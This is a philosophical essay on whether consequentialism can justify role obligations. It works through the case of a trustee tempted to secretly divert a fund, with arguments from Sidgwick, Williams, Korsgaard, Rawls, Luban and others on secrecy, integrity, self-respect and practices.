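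Smart put his secret gardener in a similar position by supposing that everyone else in society was also an act-consequentialist. He concluded that none of them would water their flowers, since what is rational for one is rational for all. This seems too quick, because if everyone else abstained, one gardener could water his flowers and do no harm, just as one of the ten trustees could do 15 units of good. In 1973 Smart wrote that the 1956 article containing this argument had "bad errors", without specifying them, and referred readers to a later version.

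The ten trustees would do best to agree that one of them should give, but they could not arrange this without telling each other. So secrecy, which protects them from setting a bad example, also makes it harder to avoid duplicating each other's gifts. This harm comes from not knowing what the others will do, and can occur even if nobody copies anyone or misreads a precedent. But it still depends on what the others will actually do, and hardly arises where most trustees would throw the clinic's letter away, so it gives no support to the hypothetical form.

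### Whether secrecy can make an act right

The example effect can give a trustee a reason to hide her deviation rather than avoid it. If both imitators would be mistaken, an open diversion makes things 45 units worse and a secret one makes them 15 units better. Hiding the diversion therefore makes a difference of 60 units, four times the benefit of the diversion itself.

Sidgwick accepted this kind of conclusion, but only after distinguishing two kinds of exception. Some exceptions amount to better rules, which the person making them can want everyone in his position to follow. For example, a consequentialist might think it right to lie about how he voted in a secret ballot, because the questioner has no business knowing and any general distrust of such answers helps keep the ballot secret. Other exceptions are good only while few people make them, and those who make them rely on everyone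 else to keep the rule.

An exception of this second kind is difficult to admit to. People's scruples about lying would weaken if they recognised that anyone may lie when he likes, whereas recognising that celibacy is permissible does not weaken their desire to marry. Scruples about other people's money would presumably weaken in the same way as scruples about lying. Sidgwick therefore held that it may be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do openly. If secrecy is perfect, he added, it may even be right to do what it would be wrong to recommend privately. He thought that conscientious people could very rarely rely on this.

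Sidgwick knew that most people reject the idea that secrecy can make an act right, and he thought their rejection was useful because social disapproval cannot deter wrongdoing that nobody sees, people are already too inclined to hide their wrongdoing, and concealment damages the habit of telling the truth. He concluded that the doctrine should itself be kept fairly secret. Philosophers call such a doctrine an esoteric morality. He added that these paradoxes would disappear in a community of only enlightened utilitarians, because nobody could expect others to follow different principles.

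Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, in *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010), defend Sidgwick with a series of examples, two of which involve people who hold a role. In one, a soldier admits to desertion, which carries life imprisonment, and begs a general for mercy because he has two small children. Only one or two people know. The general posts him behind the lines, tells everyone involved to keep quiet and has the records destroyed. If other soldiers learned that fathers could desert without punishment, the army would fight less well, but they never do, so the general may have acted rightly.

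The other example is much harder to accept. A surgeon is about to perform a difficult brain operation on a patient whose organs could save four other people, and nobody would suspect anything if the patient died. De Lazari-Radek and Singer agree that if the secret were certain to hold, and the surgeon would never be tempted to do the same in a riskier case, a consequentialist has to say that killing the patient is right. They add that nobody should recommend it, even privately. Real surgeons cannot know that these conditions hold, and patients who feared their doctors would stay away from hospitals. On this account, the horror most people feel at the example is a useful reaction to that kind of act.

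The trustee's diversion is far less shocking than the surgeon's killing, but on this view the two have the same justification. Some readers will take that as a reason to reject the sole standard. That objection is legitimate, but it no longer depends on the claim that deviating sets a bad example, because the surgeon doesn't set one.

Other critics object to secrecy itself. John Rawls and Bernard Gert hold that moral principles must be ones that people can publicly acknowledge. Hooker defends a similar requirement in *Publicity in morality* (2010), his reply to de Lazari-Radek and Singer, where he argues that moral rules must be suitable for teaching, guiding behaviour and justifying one's conduct to others. A trustee who can act as she does only in secret has no justification to offer the beneficiary.

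De Lazari-Radek and Singer reply that a definition of morality cannot settle whether a secret act is ever right. They also argue that their general can pass a test of consistency, since he can accept that anyone else in relevantly similar circumstances, including the secrecy, should do the same. They point out that Hooker allows people to break a rule to prevent a disaster. Admitting to the breach would sometimes cause another disaster, and then his theory too would seem to call for a lie.

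The publicity requirement does not have to beg the question, because someone may think that morality is by its nature a shared code without having any view about trustees. But if the requirement holds even when secrecy would do more good, the general good is no longer the only standard, and the trustee's critic has given up trying to defend the trustee's role on consequentialist grounds.

Williams made a more practical objection. He called Sidgwick's position "Government House utilitarianism" because it suited colonial administrators who decided what was good for people without consulting them. De Lazari-Radek and Singer accept much of this. People who act in secret miss criticism that might have corrected them, and members of an elite easily persuade themselves that their own privileges benefit everyone. Most people would also prefer those in positions of trust not to deceive them about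 the rules they follow. If the general good consists in satisfying preferences, deceiving the beneficiary makes his life worse in one respect even if he never finds out. An agent that serves only the general good must therefore count the harms of secrecy even when nobody discovers it, though a large enough benefit can still outweigh them.

Defending secrecy in print also invites suspicion. De Lazari-Radek and Singer give the example of a consequentialist who believes people ought to give far more than a tenth of their income to the poor, but publicly asks for a tenth because the lower figure will raise more money. In *Singer and the Noble Lie*, the economist Bryan Caplan notes that Singer has publicly settled for a target of about 10 per cent, and suspects him of doing the same. The suspicion may be unfair, but someone who has defended useful deception will find it hard to dispel.

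Sebo (2024) raises a related question about effective altruism, the movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible. A moral theory may be correct even if it implies that nobody should accept it in practice, but it is less clear that this holds for a practical project. Trusteeship is more like a practical project than a theory, since it works only if the people who set up trusts know roughly what trustees will do. The effects of their foreseeing deviations are a matter of trust rather than of the example a trustee sets.

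In practice, secrecy is rarely perfect. Suppose that discovery would lead to two mistaken copies, so that the diversion makes things 15 units better if it stays hidden and 45 units worse if it is discovered. If the probability of discovery is *d*, the expected gain is 15 − 60*d*, which is positive only if *d* is below a quarter. If a trustee has to falsify her accounts every year, with a 3 per cent chance of discovery each time, her total chance of discovery passes a quarter in the tenth year. Many real trustees who think that they can keep a secret should therefore leave the fund alone. This conclusion rests only on the harm that mistaken imitators would do, and does not assume that deviating is wrong. But in the original case nobody would ever find out, so *d* is zero and the diversion still makes things 15 units better.

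## Whether self-respect requires keeping the role

Even if nobody else learns of the diversion, the trustee will know about it, and she may say that she could not respect herself afterwards. Secrecy removes the worry about setting a bad example, but it does not weaken this reply.

"I could not respect myself" can make at least four different claims:

- Diverting the money would cause her painful feelings, such as shame.
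- It would weaken habits of hers that generally do good.
- Her reluctance is evidence that diverting the money is wrong.
- Keeping faith with the beneficiary is part of who she is.

Someone who gives this reply may mean all four claims at once, which makes the reply sound stronger than it is. The claims need separate tests, because an agent who serves only the general good can use only some of them.

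### Shame as a cost

Moral shame involves the thought that one has acted wrongly, so it fits only someone who has. If the general good is the only standard and the diversion did the most good, the trustee acted rightly and has nothing to be ashamed of. She therefore begs the question if she argues that diverting the money is wrong because it would be shameful, since anyone who thinks the diversion is right will deny that it is shameful.

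The pain of shame counts separately, because shame is unpleasant whether or not it is fitting. Suppose it would cause her 4 units of pain a year for five years. That total of 20 units is more than the 15 that the diversion gains, so leaving the fund alone would be 5 units better.

Williams discussed this kind of harm in his half of Smart and Williams, as one of the remoter effects that consequentialists bring in when a calculation gives an awkward answer. He argued that if an act had better results overall, an agent who feels bad because he thinks it was wrong is confused. If the agent knows he did right and feels bad anyway, his feelings are irrational by consequentialist standards, since they do no good. Consequentialists should discourage such feelings, and giving them a lot of weight would encourage them. They are also only one person's feelings.

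How much that last point matters depends on the stakes. One person's remorse is small compared with several lives, but it may not be small compared with 15 units. The trustee may also feel guilty about the patients if she leaves the fund alone, so only the difference between the two feelings should count. She also has a reason to get over her shame. If she could do so in a year, her shame would count for only 4 units against diverting the money, which would then be 11 units better than leaving it.

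Williams thought there was a strong case for giving such feelings no weight. He imagined a society in which most people cannot bear the sight of a small racial minority that does no particular harm. If their discomfort counts like any other, and nothing is likely to cure their prejudice soon, the calculation may favour removing the minority. A consequentialist can avoid this by refusing to count pains that arise only from views that are irrational by consequentialist standards. But then he cannot count the trustee's shame either, because it rests on the belief that a beneficial act was wrong. Classical utilitarians count every pain whatever its source, so they would have to count both the trustee's shame and the majority's discomfort.

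Counting her shame also has the strange result that the obligation binds only trustees who already feel bound by it, so it comes from their temperament rather than their role. Suppose two trustees get the same letter from the clinic, and diverting the money would cause one of them 20 units of shame and the other none. Then the conscientious trustee ought to leave her fund alone, and the callous one ought to divert his.

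### Habits and evidence

Getting rid of the shame may do more harm than the shame does, because the same feeling also holds the trustee back when she is tempted to steal or has misjudged a good cause. In his later essay *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence*, Williams compared agents like her with a lapsed Catholic who still feels guilty when he misses Mass. The Catholic wants to be free of the feeling altogether because he no longer thinks he ought to attend, but the trustee stands by hers in general, and a consequentialist will usually want her to. Williams doubted that people could keep such feelings at full strength and still set them aside whenever a calculation required it.

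This argument is not circular, because the damage to her habits happens whether or not the diversion was right. Moore warned of the same kind of damage when he said that someone who approves one breach will approve the next more readily. But the extent of the damage is a question of fact.

Nobody knows the figure for a particular trustee, and people who want to defend the role have a motive for choosing a high one. Williams complained that consequentialists accept very weak evidence for remote effects when those effects support the respectable answer. His example was the fantasy that telling a particular lie weakens the whole world's disposition to tell the truth. The effect on one trustee's scruples is much more plausible, but she still needs a reason to think it exceeds 15 units. Even a good reason to keep firm scruples may not show that this diversion is wrong, since consequentialists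 can recommend a disposition for its results without approving of every act it produces.

Her reluctance could also be evidence. A trustee with thirty years' experience may feel uneasy about a scheme before she can explain why, perhaps because similar schemes went wrong in cases she has half forgotten. If the general good is the only standard, her unease can only be evidence of a harm she has left out of the calculation. She can take it seriously without first assuming that the scheme is wrong. In the trustee's case, however, the stipulated figures already include every harm, so her unease can't be evidence of one she missed.

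Or she may take it as evidence that diverting the money is wrong even though it would do the most good. This is not circular either, and it is close to Ross's practice of treating considered convictions as the data of ethics. But it is evidence against treating the general good as the sole standard, so a trustee who accepts it has rejected step 1 of the argument.

Knowing where self-hatred comes from can weaken it. The Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard imagined a lawyer whose rich client has died and apparently left his money to medical research. Among his papers the lawyer finds a later, valid will that leaves it all to a worthless nephew, who will spend it on beer and comic books. She could easily suppress this will. She accepts David Hume's theory that people disapprove of unjust acts because such acts tend to bring down the system of justice. She would hate herself for suppressing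 the will, but she knows that this one secret act would not have the usual bad effects. Her self-hatred therefore seems groundless to her here, and she would cure herself of it if she could.

A trustee who explains her own scruples by the usefulness of trusts is in the same position as the lawyer. But Korsgaard did not conclude that the lawyer should suppress the will. The lawyer asked whether her disapproval gave her a reason, and she can ask the same about usefulness. On Hume's theory, she has no better grounds for treating usefulness as a reason than for treating her disapproval as one. Tracing a scruple to its useful effects discredits it only for someone who already accepts that good results provide reasons and scruples do not.

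### George, Jim and integrity

The best-known defence of the claim that her role is part of who she is comes from Williams, who used the cases of George and Jim to illustrate his objection to consequentialism. George is an unemployed chemist in poor health. His wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the older chemist replies that if George refuses, the job will go to someone without these scruples, who will probably pursue the research with more zeal. The older chemist is making the offer partly because this other man alarms him.

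Soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives as a warning to other protesters. The captain offers Jim, as a guest, the privilege of shooting one of them. If Jim accepts, the captain will let the other nineteen go. If he refuses, a soldier called Pedro will shoot all twenty. The captives are begging Jim to accept.

Consequentialism implies that George should take the job and Jim should shoot. Williams thought the answer about George was wrong and the answer about Jim was probably right. His main objection was that consequentialists find both answers obvious and leave out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what he himself does. On their view, George is as responsible for research he could have slowed down as for research he carries out. Williams called this negative responsibility.

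Williams then considered what consequentialism does to an agent's life. People have projects, and some of these are commitments, which people identify with much more deeply than they do with their tastes. A person may be committed to a cause, another person, an institution or a career. A consequentialist has to treat even the commitment around which he has built his life as "one satisfaction among others, and a dispensable one", and must give it up whenever other people's projects change the total enough. Williams thought this demand absurd because it cuts a person off from the convictions that his actions come from. He called it, "in the most literal sense, an attack on his integrity".

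Consequentialists tend to answer that they can count the misery of giving up a central commitment. Williams said explicitly that this misery was not his point. Once George treats his opposition to these weapons as a source of unpleasant feelings, to weigh against his family's needs and the other man's zeal, he has already adopted the consequentialist's point of view and has little basis left for disputing it.

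A trustee can have a commitment of this kind. She may have spent her adult life looking after other people's money, and may see keeping faith with them as the point of that life. She has this commitment whether or not diverting the fund is right, so appealing to it does not beg the question. But the sole standard implies that her commitment matters only through its effects on how well people's lives go, including her own. If it gives her a reason beyond those effects, the general good is not the only source of reasons. Williams accepted that conclusion, but it is incompatible with the sole standard.

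Integrity also supports a role only when the role happens to match the person's convictions. In George's case it counts against taking up a role. Another trustee may have accepted the work for the fee and cared about the clinic all along. Her deepest convictions then favour the patients, so appealing to her integrity does not protect the beneficiary. Williams did not intend his argument as a defence of roles in general, and he thought it would be "bad faith" to suppose that a person's roles could adequately define his responsibilities.

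### Bad projects and clean hands

People can be deeply committed to terrible things. Geoffrey Scarre's *Utilitarianism* (1996) quotes Genghis Khan's view that the greatest joy is to conquer one's enemies, seize their property and see their families in tears. Conquest was central to his life. He should have given it up for the sake of the people in his path, even though asking him to do so would have attacked his integrity in exactly the sense Williams described.

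Williams could accept this, since he did not claim that integrity settles what anyone ought to do. In Jim's case he thought the results should probably decide. But the example shows that a commitment can be deep without being worthy. To say that the trustee's loyalty deserves protection and Genghis's love of conquest does not, we need some standard for judging commitments. The general good is one candidate, but although it rules out the conquests, it also favours the clinic over the trustee's loyalty.

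Critics may also object to the trustee's motives. She keeps her hands clean while the patients go without, so perhaps she cares more about her own virtue than about them. Williams discussed this charge in his essay on moral self-indulgence, quoting Jonathan Glover's phrase about a "possessive attitude" towards one's own virtue. He thought the charge implied a particular kind of motive. A generous person thinks about what others need, whereas a self-indulgent one thinks about his own generosity and enjoys expressing it. Similarly, a man might act out of his great love for Isolde, or out of concern for his image of himself as a great Tristan.

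Consequentialists can have this fault too. Williams described a man who abandons someone who depended on him for the sake of the general welfare. If the man doesn't seem to care much about any of the people who benefit, we may suspect that he cares more about seeing himself as a virtuous utilitarian. A trustee who diverts the fund is open to the same suspicion, so the charge is not a reason to prefer either choice.

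Williams went on to deny that integrity is a motive, or even a virtue. Someone who shows integrity acts from what he cares about most deeply, and his thoughts are about those things. A person who says "not through me" has not yet given his reason for refusing. He may fear some kind of pollution, be too proud to let others force his hand, or simply be against killing, and only some of these motives are suspect.

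This is a good answer to the charge, but it causes a problem for the trustee's own reply. If she leaves the fund alone to keep her self-respect, she is putting concern for her own character ahead of the patients, and the charge of self-indulgence fits her fairly well. If she leaves it alone because the money is the beneficiary's, the charge does not fit, but then her reason is his ownership, and her self-respect adds nothing to it.

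### Self-respect as part of a good life

Scarre, who is broadly sympathetic to utilitarianism, tried to give self-respect more weight within the theory. He was addressing the problem of the Roman games. The Colosseum held 50,000 spectators, and if their pleasure counts, it might outweigh the agony of one victim. Even if it did not, the pleasure of a larger crowd might, and this seems the wrong way to decide whether throwing people to lions is acceptable.

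Scarre's solution starts from John Rawls's claim that self-respect is a primary good, something every rational person can be presumed to want. Scarre argues that nobody can be happy without believing that his own life has value. But his life has value because of his humanity, which other people share, so he cannot consistently value it in himself and treat it with contempt in them. The spectators who enjoy the killing therefore undermine their own self-respect and so their chance of real happiness. If Scarre is right, a consequentialist can count this loss along with the victim's suffering.

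The obvious difficulty is that contemptuous people often think very well of themselves. Scarre considered an example from the writer James Baldwin, an Alabama sheriff who despises Black people and takes pride in being white. Scarre replied that the sheriff has never imagined other people's lives from the inside, and so does not know how much more satisfying it would be to live with them in mutual respect. That may be true, but if the sheriff feels no lack of self-respect, a critic will suspect Scarre really means that the sheriff doesn't deserve any. Whether he deserves it depends on whether his conduct is wrong, so it would be circular to use undeserved self-respect to show that his conduct is wrong. To avoid this, Scarre needs to claim that the sheriff's life goes worse for him, even if he cannot see it.

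Scarre acknowledged the limits of his argument. In one of his cases, the Prince of Verona holds a prisoner whom the Montague family accuses of murder. The Prince has questioned the man and is convinced he is innocent. The Montagues threaten to storm the palace unless the Prince executes him within the hour, and the riot would kill many people. In another, surgeons could kill a convicted robber, Green, and use his kidneys to save a scientist and a composer. Most people think the Prince should not execute the prisoner and the surgeons should not kill Green.

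Self-respect does not clearly rule out killing one person to save several. The killing seems to treat the victim as a mere means, but respect for humanity is also a reason to keep people alive. Someone who reluctantly kills one person to save several may be acting out of deep respect for human life, unlike the spectators in the Colosseum. Scarre then appealed to the victim's loss of autonomy (his freedom to decide what becomes of him), but the people who would otherwise die are autonomous too. He admitted that if the Prince and the surgeons want only to preserve as many autonomous people as possible, it is "unclear why the Prince or the surgeons should forfeit their self-respect".

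Scarre did not take this to show that the killings are right. He thought deontologists were no better off, because they could not explain why it is wrong to kill one person to prevent more killings. But his admission matters for role obligations, because the Prince holds an office, and his duty not to execute the innocent is far more serious than the trustee's duty to keep a tenth of a fund intact. The trustee feels no contempt for her beneficiary either. She gives his interests the same weight as each patient's and finds that the patients' interests together outweigh his. If the Prince could keep his self-respect after executing an innocent man, she could presumably keep hers after paying for a clinic.

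### Self-respect as a second standard

Other philosophers connect self-respect with something besides the general good. In *Servility and self-respect*, first published in The Monist's 1973 issue on women's liberation, Thomas E. Hill asked why servility seems to be a vice. A submissive housewife seems to have some moral defect, yet if she sacrifices only her own interests, it is hard to see who has a right to complain. In *Self-respect reconsidered*, Hill recalls his answer that people can lack self-respect by failing to appreciate their equal basic rights as human beings. They may not know they have this equal status, or they may value it too little.

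Suppose that the wife's deference makes her 5 units worse off and her family 8 units better off, with every effect counted, and that no other arrangement would do more good. An agent who serves only the general good then has no objection to it. Hill still objects, because he thinks she ought to value her equal status even if ignoring it would make the total higher. He therefore treats equal rights as a standard separate from the general good.

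Even if we accept Hill's standard, it does not by itself apply to the trustee. If she diverted the fund, she would not be undervaluing her own rights. If she undervalued anyone's, it would be the beneficiary's, and she would be failing to respect him. Kantian duties to oneself raise the same difficulty. *Kantian Duties to the Self Explained and Defended* describes them as duties that essentially involve the agent alone and that typically, but not essentially, affect her well-being. Such a duty could bind the trustee even if keeping it did nobody any good, so it cannot rest on the general good. It would also be an odd explanation of why misusing a fund is wrong, since the beneficiary has the most reason to complain.

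*Goods Beyond Price and other Apparent Anachronisms* (1980) openly adopts another standard, arguing that the purpose of common morality is to make people worthy of respect, above all in their own eyes, and not to make them happy. Its example is a proposal to hand over the dying Shah of Iran in exchange for some fifty hostages. It treats the balance of benefits as debatable but says that its point concerns the kind of case this is. An agent with that view of morality could refuse to betray a trust without claiming that the betrayal would do more harm than good. But she needs an account of what makes someone worthy of respect that doesn't simply repeat that worthy people keep their trusts.

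Korsgaard tried to supply the missing foundation. She held that people can step back from any impulse and ask whether it gives them a reason to act. They answer by consulting their practical identity, a description under which they value themselves and find their lives worth living. Most people have a jumble of such identities, such as friend, member of a religion or citizen of a country. Each identity gives them reasons to act, and their obligations come from what it forbids. Korsgaard thought that a person who violates the identities that matter most to her stops being who she is. On this account, a trustee who says that she could not live with herself may be stating the source of her obligation, not just predicting how she would feel.

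But serving the general good can also be a practical identity. Someone who values herself above all as a servant of everyone's welfare would betray that identity by leaving the fund alone. So practical identity by itself does not decide between the beneficiary and the clinic. Korsgaard recognised a similar gap in her own argument. She thought the argument showed that a free agent must act on some law she gives herself, but an egoist can do this by making her own interests her law. To reach morality, the agent must also think of herself as a citizen of what Kant called the kingdom of ends, a community of all rational beings. Its members act only on principles they could all agree to follow together in a workable system of cooperation. *A Reconstruction of Korsgaard on Autonomy's Objective Value* likewise holds that, on her broader view, we universally value the identity of a potential citizen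 of this kingdom, rather than freedom in itself.

The standard of what rational people could agree on gives the trustee a possible reason to leave the fund alone, because beneficiaries could hardly agree to let trustees secretly take their money whenever doing so would increase the total good. This reason is not circular, because it does not assume that diverting the money is wrong. But the standard can rule out an act that does the most good, so an agent whose only standard is the general good cannot appeal to it.

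That agent can still worry about what the diversion would do to her character, but how much she should worry depends on her circumstances. If she is a trustee with thirty years of work ahead and dozens of funds to look after, the danger of becoming less scrupulous might well outweigh 15 units. That danger would matter very little if she were retiring next week and would never handle anyone else's money again.

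## Offices defined by rules, and what the institution's benefits justify

If someone asks a trustee why she won't pay for a clinic out of the fund, she will probably say that she is a trustee and trustees may not give the money away, without mentioning her character. Rawls (1955), in *Two Concepts of Rules*, tried to show that a utilitarian can accept this answer as it stands. Utilitarians had tried to defend promises by looking for some harm in breaking them, such as lost confidence. Rawls thought they should instead judge the whole institution of promising by the general good, and then let its rules decide what people who have promised may do.

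### Judge and legislator

Rawls used the word "practice" for any activity specified by a system of rules that defines offices, moves, penalties, defences and so on, such as games, trials and parliaments. He argued that justifying a practice is different from justifying a particular act within it, and his first example was punishment.

Rawls concluded that people who think wrongdoers deserve punishment and people who think punishment must do some good can both be right, because their reasons belong to two different offices. In his example, a son asks his father why J went to jail yesterday, and the father answers that J robbed a bank and a court found him guilty. A judge needs this kind of answer, which looks back at what J did. If the son asks instead why people put other people in jail at all, the father may say that it protects good people from bad ones. A legislator needs this second kind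 of answer, which looks ahead to the results of having prisons.

E. F. Carritt objected that utilitarianism would allow officials to hang an innocent man. If a cruel crime became common and nobody could catch the criminals, hanging him would deter others as well as hanging a guilty man would, provided that everyone thought he was guilty. Rawls asked who would have the authority to decide this, and imagined an institution, which he called "telishment", that grants it. Senior judges, after consulting the chief of police, the minister of justice and a committee of the legislature, may arrange the conviction of an innocent man whenever they think it would be best for society. The only limit is that a wave of similar crimes must be under way.

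Rawls thought it very unlikely that the benefits of telishment, an institution for punishing the innocent, could justify it. The officials would be systematically deceiving everyone, so nobody could check whether they were staying within their powers. Citizens would not know whether a convict had committed a crime or whether they would be next. Punishment also works somewhat like a list of prices, since knowing the penalty for a crime in advance discourages people from committing it. Telishment would be like a shop that changed its prices at random and told customers what they owed after they had agreed to buy.

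This is convincing about the institution, but Carritt's official can frame the man without an institution that authorizes it, just as Scarre's Prince of Verona could have his innocent prisoner killed. One framing that stays secret will not change how citizens think of their courts. Rawls therefore also needs to show that an official ought to stay within the powers a justified institution gives him, even when exceeding them once would do more good.

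### Why "it was best on the whole" is no defence

Rawls agreed with Ross that it seems wrong to defend breaking a promise just by saying that it had better results. He explained that the purpose of promising is to let others plan, so people who promise give up the right to decide later on the basis of what would be best. If they could always justify breaking a promise by appealing to the general good, there would be little point in asking for one.

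The practice of promising allows some defences, and someone who has promised can consider whether one applies. But if he says only that breaking his promise was best on the whole, Rawls thought we would wonder whether he knew what "I promise" means, even if he is sincere and his belief is reasonable. We would correct a child who offered this excuse, and doing so is part of how we teach children what a promise is.

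Rawls made an exception for cases where the consequences of keeping the promise would be extremely severe. Nobody can list every exception to a rule in advance, so every practice has to rely partly on people's good sense. The trustee would presumably have a defence if a city were burning, but not if the only reason were a gain of 15 units.

He did not say what counts as severe, and to a consequentialist the two cases differ only in the amount of good at stake. But a high threshold can be useful for the same reason that the rule is. Suppose the only excuse trustees could give for breaking the rule was that they had prevented a loss of 1,000 units. A trustee who overrates a clinic by 20 units can easily mistake a harmful diversion for a beneficial one, but she will hardly ever mistake it for the prevention of a disaster. A legislator can therefore allow an exception for disasters without giving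 trustees a general right to weigh each case.

Rawls thought philosophers had overlooked this because they had the wrong idea of rules. On what he called the summary conception, a rule is a report of past decisions. For example, someone decides it would be best not to tell a dying patient what his illness is, decides the same way in similar cases, and makes that a rule. The patient, his question and the answer could exist without the rule. Anyone may set the rule aside when it seems to give the wrong result, and people who could calculate perfectly would not need it. Smart's comparison of moral rules to a sailor's almanac fits this conception well.

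On the practice conception, the rules come first because they make certain acts possible. A person can throw a ball, run or swing a piece of wood without any rules, but nobody can steal a base unless the game of baseball exists. If a batter asked for a fourth strike because it would be best on this occasion, people would take it as a joke. He may argue that baseball would be better with four strikes, but then, as Rawls put it, he has moved from the office of a player to that of a reformer, because he is proposing a rule for every batter.

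Trusteeship is a practice in this sense. Without the law and customs of trusts, a woman could look after somebody's money, but she could not be his trustee or commit a breach of trust. Rawls's account also gives a court a clear reason to find against a trustee who commits such a breach, since the rules of her office do not allow the defence that she did more good.

Allan (2020), in *John Rawls*, thinks this frees utilitarians from having to be two-faced, as Smart's judge was. A judge who follows Rawls can honestly say that the trustee broke the rules and had no defence. But he could honestly say this even if he thought she ought to have broken them. To avoid the double standard, he has to believe that the rules settle what she ought to do as well as what a trustee is permitted to do.

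### Stepping outside the practice

Suppose a batter sees a child fall onto a railway line behind the field, drops his bat and runs to help. He has stopped playing, but he understands the rules and isn't asking for an exception to them, such as a fourth strike.

The trustee can take the same attitude to her office. She agrees that paying the clinic would be a breach of trust and that no court should accept her excuse. But she wants to know whether to go on acting as a trustee this afternoon, and she cannot learn that from the rules of trusteeship. "A trustee may not do this" remains true even if diverting the money is right. It counts against diverting the money only if she has a reason to act as a trustee now, and to assume that she has one begs the question.

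Rawls also cannot say that the trustee's act can be described only within the practice. She can pay a clinic without exercising any power of a trustee, just as a batter can run without playing baseball. Payment depends on other practices, such as money and banking, but she is not proposing to break their rules. Her act, described simply as a payment to the clinic, raises the total from 100 to 115.

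Rawls discussed this difficulty in a footnote, using the example of a son's promise to his dying father about the family estate. Nobody else knows of the promise. As a promisor, the son may not weigh the case on its merits, so Rawls supposed that he takes up the office of a reformer instead, leaving aside whether he has any right to. As a reformer, he may appeal to the general good, but only to decide what the rule should be. If promisors could plead the general good in cases like his, nobody could give or receive a kind of promise that people often want. He will see this and want to keep the rule, so as a promisor he must still keep his word.

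This is the best reply on Rawls's behalf, and invented figures can strengthen it. Suppose that letting trustees plead the general good would lead to 100 diversions a year. Half are justified and gain 15 units each, and half are mistaken and lose 30 each. The net loss is 750 units a year, even before counting the people who stop setting up trusts. A reformer should certainly refuse to allow the plea. If the trustee can think about the clinic only as a trustee or as a reformer, she cannot approve of diverting the money.

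But she can also consider only what she herself should do, without proposing a rule for other trustees. She knows that her own diversion would be one of the justified ones, and because it is secret, it will not lead to any of the other 99. The reformer's reason for refusing the plea is therefore not a reason for her to leave the money alone.

Rawls might answer that she gave up this right when she accepted the trust. That is a plausible account of what accepting a trust means, and it implies that she would be going back on something. But it does not give an agent who serves only the general good a reason to keep her commitment when breaking it would do more good. Rawls argued that people should give up this right because the practice works better if they do, and the practice will work just as well after one secret breach.

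The legal scholar David Wasserman made a similar objection in *Should a Good Lawyer Do the Right Thing?* (1990), a review of Luban's work. According to Wasserman, Rawls did not explain why practices justified by their results should create duties that hardly depend on results. If the best practice allows no exceptions, then either people do not always have a duty to follow it, or its benefits somehow give them a duty to follow it even when doing so brings no benefit. Wasserman thought the second claim was difficult to defend. He added that someone who breaks the rule to achieve a greater good is hardly a free-rider. This point applies to the trustee, who gains nothing for herself.

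The philosopher Michael Thompson objected that Rawls's idea of a practice fits games as well as promises. A batter who hits the ball well has a reason to run, but not a moral one, so belonging to a practice cannot by itself make the reason to keep a promise moral. Thompson took Rawls to hold a "transfer principle", by which an act within a justified practice is itself justified. Salvatore (2015), in *Thompson on Rawls and Practices*, denies that Rawls held any such formal principle. She reads him as saying that utilitarianism is a theory for institutions and was never meant to guide individual choices.

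On her reading, the trustee is wrong to judge the diversion by the general good at all. This rejects step 2 of the argument for deviating, which moves from the general good as the sole standard to doing the most good on each occasion. That rejection needs its own defence, because someone who values institutions only for the good they do will want to know why she should ignore the good she could do herself.

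Rawls thought that practices define relatively few of the actions in moral life, and that his account suited legal arguments better than most moral ones. He also denied that the account was conservative. A trustee who accepts it may campaign to abolish trusts, but she may not empty the fund as if they had already been abolished.

### From the institution to the act

Rawls's distinction matters in the professions, where people often defend their conduct by appealing to the value of the system they work in. Luban and Wendel, in *Philosophical Legal Ethics*, date the modern philosophical study of lawyers' ethics to the 1970s and say its first wave dealt with conflicts between ordinary morality and the lawyer's role. Luban, in *Misplaced Fidelity*, describes the usual picture of that role as partisanship, neutrality and non-accountability. On this picture, the lawyer does everything the law allows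 to help her client win, does not let her opinion of the client's aims affect her work, and bears no moral responsibility for the result.

Luban thought that this picture excused far too much, but he did not want to ignore roles either. In *Lawyers and Justice* (1988) he proposed that someone who does something in a role that would ordinarily be wrong must justify it in four steps, which Wasserman quotes:

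1. The institution is justified because it does moral good.
2. The role is justified by the structure of the institution.
3. The obligations are justified because they are essential to the role.
4. The act is justified because the obligations require it.

The agent then weighs this justification against the wrong the act involves. Luban's example is a logistics officer for a famine relief charity who needs trucks from a powerful local boss. She overhears him sending a killer after a man, and he tells her she will get no trucks if the man is warned and escapes. Luban thought she could justify keeping silent, because the food would save many innocent lives. An anthropologist in the same village who had to keep silent to protect her research could not justify her silence this way, because an advance in anthropology is not worth a man's life.

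The chain works for the logistics officer because each link is causal. If she speaks, she gets no trucks, and without trucks the food does not arrive. Wasserman objects that lawyers can seldom make a similar claim. He tested the chain on the Lake Pleasant case, which Luban had used to show that the chain could excuse a defence lawyer.

A man charged with one murder told his lawyers about two other victims, both teenagers, whom the police had listed as missing. The lawyers found the bodies and photographed them, but did not reveal this until much later. Meanwhile the families kept hoping that their children were alive. Luban defended the lawyers' silence on the grounds that their duty of confidentiality required it, that an adequate criminal defence requires confidentiality, that the adversary system requires an adequate defence, and that the system protects individuals against a powerful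 state.

Wasserman pointed out that "requires" changes its meaning over the course of the argument. The duty of confidentiality requires silence only in the sense that the duty consists of keeping silent. The practice of confidentiality may be necessary for criminal defence, because defendants would not talk to lawyers who were free to repeat what they heard. But the practice could easily survive one disclosure. Luban's phrase "general duty of confidentiality" could refer either to these lawyers' duty or to the whole practice, so the change is easy to miss.

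The gap is the difference between an average and a marginal effect. Suppose confidentiality does 100,000 units of good a year across 10,000 cases, or 10 units per case. If telling the families would do 8 units of good, silence seems better by 2. But 10 is only the average, and one disclosure might reduce the total by 1 unit or by nothing. If it reduces the total by 1, telling the families is better by 7.

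Luban might reply that an adequate defence for this client depended on silence. Wasserman answered that even then, one inadequate defence does little to weaken everybody's protection against the state. He also suggested that the lawyers could have tipped off the authorities without making their client suspicious, which seems optimistic. If the man had told nobody else where the bodies were, he would know who had talked, and prosecutors might use what they found against him. A consequentialist should count these harms, and they might even be enough to justify silence. But they would be the same if criminal defence in general did very little good, so they do not depend on the first link of the chain.

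Luban created part of this difficulty by insisting that professionals consider the consequences of what they do. He thought only a prig or a moral monster could follow a role's rules while always refusing to consider the people it hurt. This view is attractive, but once the lawyers are weighing consequences, they can't count the value of the whole adversary system as a reason for silence when only their own silence is at stake.

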